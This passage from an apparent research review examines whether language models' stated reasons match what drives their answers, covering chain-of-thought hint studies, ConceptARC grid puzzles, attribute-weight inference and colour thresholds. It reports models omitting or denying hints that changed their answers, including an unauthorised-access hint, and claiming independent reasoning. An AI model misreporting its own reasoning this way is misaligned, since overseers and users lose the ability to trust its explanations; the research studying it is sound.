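How often a scorer finds a mention of the hint also depends on whether they check the reasoning or the final answer. In *Lie to Me*, a rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a final answer can also omit the hint simply because it only names an option. Still, someone who sees only the final answers would learn about far fewer of the hints.

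### Leaving out the cue or denying it

An explanation that leaves out the cue may contain no false statement about the model. This is different from naming the wrong rule. Suppose a row of (A)s has moved a model's answer from (B) to (A). It could write any of the following:

| What the model writes | Mentions the pattern? | Says the answer depended on it? | Account of its own choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
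| "The earlier answers were all (A), so I choose (A)." | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Arguments for (A), and nothing about the pattern | No | No | Incomplete |
| "The earlier answers were all (A), but I reached (A) independently." | Yes | No | Wrong |
| "I choose only by working out the solution." | No | No | Wrong |

A scorer that accepts any mention of the cue would accept the first and third rows, although the third is a misreport. Requiring the explanation to rely on the cue would leave only the first, but would group the incomplete explanation with the two wrong ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues partly avoid this by using three classes, for explanations that rely on the cue, mention but dismiss it, or don't mention it. Their last class still combines the second and fourth rows.

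Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many of the explanations in such studies are incomplete rather than unfaithful. Writing compresses a complicated process, so any explanation leaves things out. If a model omits a hint only because it had to select, it should mention the hint in some other attempts. They therefore sampled 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations would acknowledge the hint. When a sample contains $n$ answers changed by the hint, and $c$ of their explanations acknowledge it, the estimate is

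$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

When the shortcut was a professor's suggestion, the chance that Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 explanations was close to 90%. For two small Llama models, the chance rose less with additional attempts and stayed below 50%. When the shortcut was black squares or an answer hidden in the question's data, additional attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

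A model can reach the 90% figure without acknowledging the hint often. If every question had the same rate, a model that acknowledged the hint in only 13% of its explanations would do so at least once in 16 attempts for about 90% of questions, since $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. The result shows that the model can mention the professor, but a user who reads one explanation would usually still not learn about the professor. For the squares, the cue that most resembles an ambiguous training set, the test gives little support to the idea that the models were merely selecting.

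Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions it. This suggests that a cue may change the arguments a model produces, which then change its answer. If so, the written reasoning helps produce the answer but omits the cue that influenced it.

Sometimes the reasoning doesn't support the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a model that argued a refrigerator was further from the camera than a door, then abruptly concluded that the refrigerator was closer. They call this *inconsistent reasoning* and found it more often when a cue pointed to the wrong answer. A reader can notice the contradiction without knowing about the cue, which isn't possible when a model makes up a coherent argument for the wrong option.

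### Do models prefer the respectable rule?

Models usually say they solved the question, which is a more respectable reason for an answer than that the earlier answers were all (A). Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Their best evidence comes from image classification, where models often acknowledged using the background to decide whether a bird was a water bird or a land bird. When asked whether a person's hair was blond, many models mentioned gender, but none admitted relying on it. Chua and Evans similarly speculate that citing a professor may be more acceptable than admitting to changing an answer because a user asked "Are you sure?". Their reasoning models almost never acknowledged that question's influence.

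Training could produce such a preference. Chua and Evans paired responses that gave the same answer, but only one response in each pair acknowledged the cue. They had GPT-4o rate how well each response followed the user's instructions, and it usually rated the one that left out the cue higher. If developers train a model on ratings like these, the model will learn to leave such cues out of its explanations. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the rating systems that developers use.

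But respectability doesn't explain all the results. In *Lie to Me*, models most often acknowledged the hint about unauthorised access to the answers, which is not a respectable source. That hint is unusual in an exam question and included an instruction to use the information, so it may have been harder to ignore. A black square next to one option is also visible in the text. But a model has to compare several examples to report the always-(A) pattern, and it may respond to the pattern without being able to describe it. An experimenter could check this by asking the model where the correct answers appear in the examples. If it answers correctly, its failure to mention the pattern needs another explanation.

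Models may also be more likely to acknowledge a shortcut when it conflicts with the correct answer. Reasoning models in the image experiments by Balasubramanian and colleagues were more likely to acknowledge a cue when it pointed away from the correct answer. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that has worked out one answer and sees another marked as correct has a discrepancy to discuss. A model sorting strings by length may have no such discrepancy, because neither rule is the correct solution.

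The two possible rules in the lizard strings are also equally legitimate. The studies of cues show that models can follow a shortcut without reporting it, but they don't show which of two equally legitimate rules, such as keyword and length, a model would name.

A model's explanations can become more accurate without its self-knowledge improving. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes training a model to reason the same way whether or not a prompt contains a biasing feature. Training on one such feature also reduced biased reasoning for eight others. After this training, the explanation "I solved the question" is true more often, but only because the model's behaviour has moved closer to it.

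An experimenter could test respectability directly by pairing the length rule with "contains 'lizard'" in one ambiguous set and with "expresses a positive opinion" in another, then fine-tuning models to sort by length in both cases. If the models' explanations gave the opinion rule more often than the "lizard" rule, their explanations might be biased towards the more respectable rule. The comparison would work only if observers who saw the examples named the two rival rules equally often.

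## Stated rules on puzzles and choices with unplanned ambiguity

In the ArticulateRules answers that Sherburn and colleagues reviewed, no model stated an unintended rule that fit the examples. Newer models often state such rules when they solve ConceptARC, a collection of grid puzzles modelled on the abstract reasoning test ARC. Each puzzle shows two to four pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The designers had one transformation in mind for each puzzle, but so few pairs can easily fit others.

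In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded. The models received the grids either as images or as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. They had to return a rule in words and a finished grid. The researchers compared the models' results with data from an earlier study in which people solved the same puzzles as images and described their rules.

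### Three grades of rule

The researchers read the rules and sorted them into three grades:

- *Correct-intended* rules capture the idea the designers had in mind.
- *Correct-unintended* rules fit all the example pairs but rely on something else.
- *Incorrect* rules don't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the grids contain several coloured shapes, and the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom ones. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude gave nearly the same rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. The designers had assigned the colour codes arbitrarily, but Gemini's rule fit every example, so it counted as correct-unintended. The rule from o3 was to remove every shape of the smallest size, but this didn't fit all the examples, so it counted as incorrect.

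Gemini's rule and the intended one are both candidate rules, and the new grid is a disambiguating probe if they give different outputs for it. Here Gemini's output was wrong. In another puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle of a row, Claude listed the colours that occurred least often, sorted them by code and chose the second. This produced the correct output, so anyone who checked only the output would have concluded that Claude had applied the intended rule.

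The table shows which rules came with correct outputs. The models worked from text at a medium reasoning setting and could run Python code.

| | Puzzles with correct output | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Incorrect rule | Could not be graded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
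| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct outputs therefore came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The true gap could be much smaller, because the researchers couldn't grade almost a fifth of the people's rules. The figure for people would be 26% if all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, and 9% if they were left out of the calculation.

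People saw pictures, so they had no colour codes to sort by. But when o3 worked from images, 30% of its correct outputs still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, which suggests that the digits weren't the only cause. This evidence is weaker than the text results because o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles from images and could use Python to turn the images back into numbers.

Some unintended rules differ from the intended ones more in wording than in effect. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to delete a magenta cell if it touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. This is close to a definition of "outside", so on many grids it would give the same output as a rule that used the word. By contrast, changing the colours can change the output of a rule based on colour codes.

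To test whether models rely on the digit codes, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?". In two runs, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. They suggest that training on ARC puzzles fitted the model too closely to the digits, and that the model may use numerical shortcuts. The symbols may also be harder for the model to read as a grid.

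### How many test grids it takes

According to the published percentages, a single test grid exposed about half of the unintended rules that the three models stated with text input. The models stated 158 of these rules alongside correct outputs, where the grid did not expose them, and about 154 alongside wrong ones.

The test grids for one puzzle often share the same accidental pattern, so adding more grids may not expose a rule that relies on it. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. If each extra grid instead had an independent one-in-two chance of exposing such a rule, only about one rule in a thousand would go undetected after ten grids.

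Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a generator that represents each puzzle as a program, so it can produce as many grids as needed. Their collection, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles, each with three example pairs and ten test grids. They used ten test grids to judge more reliably whether a model had found the rule or was exploiting incidental features such as colour. They tested only models with publicly available weights. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

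The model solved 63.5% of individual grids. If its success on each grid were independent, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles ($0.635^{10} \approx 0.01$). So it had probably found the right rule for many of the puzzles it solved completely. In the 70% of puzzles where it got some grids right and others wrong, it may have used an unintended rule that gives the same answers as the intended one on some of the grids. It may also have used different rules for different grids, or made slips, since a grid with one wrong cell counts as a failure. Mondorf and colleagues scored the grids and not the stated rules, so their results don't show which of these happened.

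More example pairs can also reduce the ambiguity. A small network that they trained from scratch on three examples per puzzle solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so in 58.3%. Extra lizard strings would not help in this way, but the generator varies the grids within each puzzle, so an accidental pattern that fits three examples is less likely to fit 24. (A network trained from scratch would probably improve with more data in any case.)

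Reviewers found that 6.2% of the generated puzzles were inconsistent or ambiguous, and the researchers corrected them. Other ambiguous puzzles may remain, because a reviewer who never thinks of sorting shapes by colour code won't notice that this rule also fits.

### Does the stated rule describe the output?

In text puzzles, the output matched the stated rule in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. These models stated unintended rules and then produced the outputs that followed from them. In the studies of cues, by contrast, models often did not mention the shortcut that had changed their answer.

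It is still weak evidence of self-knowledge. Beger and colleagues asked for the rule and the grid in a single answer, with the rule first, so the model could follow the rule it had just written. A reasoning model may also have chosen a rule and worked out the grid before it began its answer, in which case it would have copied the stated rule from its reasoning. Each rule also had to match only one output, which many other rules would match too.

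With images, the match rate also stayed above 90%, even though o3 stated the intended rule and still produced a wrong grid on about a fifth of the puzzles. The graders must have counted many of these as matches because the model seemed to have misread the picture. That is reasonable for learning which rule the model was trying to apply, but it makes the match rate less strict than it sounds.

The stated rule also varied between runs. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, using text and no Python. The rule received the same grade in all three runs in only 54% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. If o3's grades had the same overall frequencies but no connection to the puzzle, all three would have matched about 25% of the time. So the puzzle influences which kind of rule a model states, but doesn't determine it.

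Some of this variation comes from the grading, since two people independently grading the same rule agreed only 85% of the time. But two runs with the same grade can contain different rules. Gemini might sort by size in one run and by colour code in the next, and both rules would count as unintended. The overall share of each grade was stable across runs, so averages alone would not show the changes.

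Such variation can make a correct report look false if an experimenter asks for the rule in one conversation and tests it in another. The experimenter could avoid this by having a model solve all ten ConceptARC-100 grids in one conversation, and asking for its rule before the grids in half of the conversations and after them in the rest. The informative cases would be those where the stated rule predicts the model's wrong outputs, because the intended rule can't predict them.

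### Inferring the criterion from thousands of choices

Many decisions depend on several factors rather than a single rule. For example, someone choosing between two medicines may give some weight to safety and some to effectiveness. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) estimated such weights from a model's behaviour and compared them with the reason the model gave.

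Each problem offered two options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the aim was the best outcome for patients after five years. Other problems concerned public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to answer in one line with its choice and the most important attribute, such as "A. Safety."

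The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. For each model, setting and topic, they fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices. If $p$ is the probability that the model chooses option A, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $d_f$, which ranges from −2 to 2, is the number of levels by which A is better than B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the attribute's weight. The product $\beta_f d_f$ is the attribute's contribution to the choice.

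Suppose the weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety, 0.5 for adherence and 0.4 for durability, and $\beta_0$ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, but two levels worse on adherence and one level worse on durability. The contributions are 1.0, 1.6, −1.0 and −0.4. They add up to 1.2, which gives A a probability of about 77%. Safety contributes most, so it is the main reason for this choice, even though efficacy has the largest weight.

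On problems not used to fit it, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for equal weighting of every attribute. But the attribute the model named matched the one with the largest contribution only 61.0% of the time. The match rate was lowest for GPT-5-nano on software without extended reasoning, at 36.8%, and highest for GPT-5-mini on policies with extended reasoning, at 85.2%. Extended reasoning raised the match rate in all three topics for every model except Ministral.

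The 61% is hard to interpret. In the main analysis, the inferred attribute is the strongest reason for the choice the regression predicts. About a fifth of the time, the model makes the other choice. The inferred attribute then favours the option the model rejected, so even a perfect report would count as a mismatch. In some analyses, Freedman and Toni instead took the inferred attribute to be the strongest reason for the model's actual choice. The named attribute then differed from the inferred one in 42% of cases in the quarter of problems where the two largest contributions were closest, and in 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

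Guessing would also be right more than one time in four, even with four attributes. If the researchers drew the levels evenly at random, an option had only one attribute in its favour 56% of the time. A model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would match the strongest reason for its choice about 77% of the time if its choices were unrelated to the number of advantages, and about 59% of the time if it always chose the option with more advantages.

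The researchers also asked the same model, in a new conversation that didn't mention its choice, to score how decisive each attribute was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the inferred one 61.3% of the time. On average, models named the reason for their own choices no better than a copy that didn't know what they had chosen. This test is close to the observer baseline, in which a fresh copy of the model sees the same input, but here the copy was judging the problem, not guessing another model's reason. Even so, the result gives no sign that the reports contained extra information about the models.

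When the stated and inferred attributes differed, the inferred one mattered more to the choice. In 314 such cases from three of the settings, removing the inferred attribute from the problem changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for removing the stated one. Some of these changes would have happened anyway. Across the whole study, two answers to reordered or repeated versions of the same problem disagreed on the choice 27% of the time and on the stated attribute 38%.

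The models were selective about which attributes they named. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label, models named the irrelevant attribute in less than 0.5% of cases. The study included no people, so it can't show whether people would describe their own trade-offs better.

### A colour threshold that models set and then ignore

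Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, compared models with people. They coloured in between 0% and 100% of each object in a set of black-and-white line drawings. Some objects had their usual colour, such as a red apple, some had an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry, and some were plain shapes, which have no usual colour. Five vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, named the colour of each object and stated a threshold, the share of an object that must have a colour before the object counts as that colour. An answer follows the model's stated rule if it names the colour when the coloured share reaches the threshold and says "white" when it doesn't.

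GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases with objects that have a strong usual colour. This figure seems to come from the range of colouring where it did worst, since all the models nearly always followed their rules when an object was completely white or completely coloured. On a broader measure, the average distance between a model's answers and its stated rule, GPT-5-mini scored 25 percentage points for objects in their usual colour and 12 for shapes. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 9 and 6 points.

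GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the coloured area accurately, so misjudging it doesn't explain these failures. The models' knowledge of the objects seems to have influenced their answers. All five called most objects coloured when only 20% of their area had the usual colour. Four of them named the usual colour for 15% to 25% of the completely white drawings, but never did this with shapes.

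The stated threshold also depended on the picture. As the coloured share rose from 0% to 100%, Qwen3.5-9B's stated threshold for objects in their usual colour rose from 30% to over 60%, while GPT-5's moved by only a few points. The change disappeared when the researchers asked for the rule before showing the picture. For one apple that was 10% red, Claude Opus 4.6 gave thresholds of 30%, 30%, 65% and 75%, depending on how and when they asked. Twice it set the threshold at 30% and then called the apple red. One of those times, it had just estimated that 15% to 25% of the apple was red and described it as "predominantly white".

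The 173 people who took part each judged 90 pictures and used a slider to set a threshold, either before or after the pictures.

| | Average stated threshold | Threshold implied by their answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule first | 60% | 33% |
| Pictures first | 52% | 26% |

People began to call objects coloured at about half of their stated threshold. At the levels of colouring where they did worst, only about 30% of their answers followed their stated rule, no better than GPT-5-mini's worst result. The claim in Nemitz and colleagues' subtitle, "Humans Follow Introspective Rules, VLMs Don't", therefore depends on why people missed their thresholds. They argue that people tried to follow their rules but overestimated how much of each object was coloured.

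Earlier research found that people overestimate coloured areas by only 10% to 20%. Overestimation could explain the results here only if an object that was one-third coloured looked 60% coloured. The researchers asked the models, but not the people, to estimate the coloured share, so they couldn't check this directly. They also report that more than 80% of people's answers fit the threshold implied by those same answers. This shows that people were consistent, but not that they described their rule correctly.

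A clearer difference is that people treated apples, blue strawberries and plain shapes alike, while the models didn't. People who had first stated a rule required more colour before naming it, so stating the rule seems to have affected their answers.

The question about thresholds may also misrepresent how models decide, because it requires a percentage even from a model that doesn't use a threshold. A model might call the apple red because it treats the white part of the drawing as paper that nobody has coloured in yet. Any threshold it stated would then be wrong.

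### Why agreement is high in some designs and low in others

The table includes the experiment by Loo and colleagues, in which GPT-4 learned the meaning of an invented word.

| Study | When the model states its rule | What the rule has to match | Kind of rule | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loo and colleagues | Before labelling | The next group of labels | Exact condition | Over 95% |
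| Beger and colleagues | Before the grid, in the same answer | That one grid | Step-by-step procedure | 92% to 98% with text |
| Freedman and Toni | After the choice, in the same line | Weights inferred from thousands of other choices | Most important of several attributes | 61% |
| Nemitz and colleagues | Before or after naming the colour | The colour named for the same picture | Numerical threshold | About 40% for GPT-5-mini at its worst |

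Answers tend to match the stated rule more often when the model states the rule first, but order isn't enough, since models also broke colour thresholds they had just set. The type of answer probably matters too. Filling in a grid of a hundred cells is hard without some procedure, and the stated rule provides one. But a model can answer "red" without using any rule, so the usual colour of apples can determine the answer even after the model has written "30%" as its threshold.

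The number of cases matters because a rule that fits one output may fail on the next. An attribute weight has to fit thousands of choices, while a rule for one grid has to fit only that grid. The model may also never have represented the attribute weight in a form it could report.

Agreement also depends on whether the model has an exact rule to state. If safety contributes 1.6 to a choice and efficacy contributes 1.5, naming efficacy as the main factor is only slightly wrong, but it counts as a complete mismatch. Near misses of this kind don't occur when the rule is an exact condition.

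The lizard strings combine features of these designs. The candidate rules are exact, as in the experiment by Loo and colleagues, but a model can write True or False as easily as "red", without working through either rule. It might also weigh both the keyword and the length, in which case its most accurate report would be something like "mainly the keyword, but long strings count for more".
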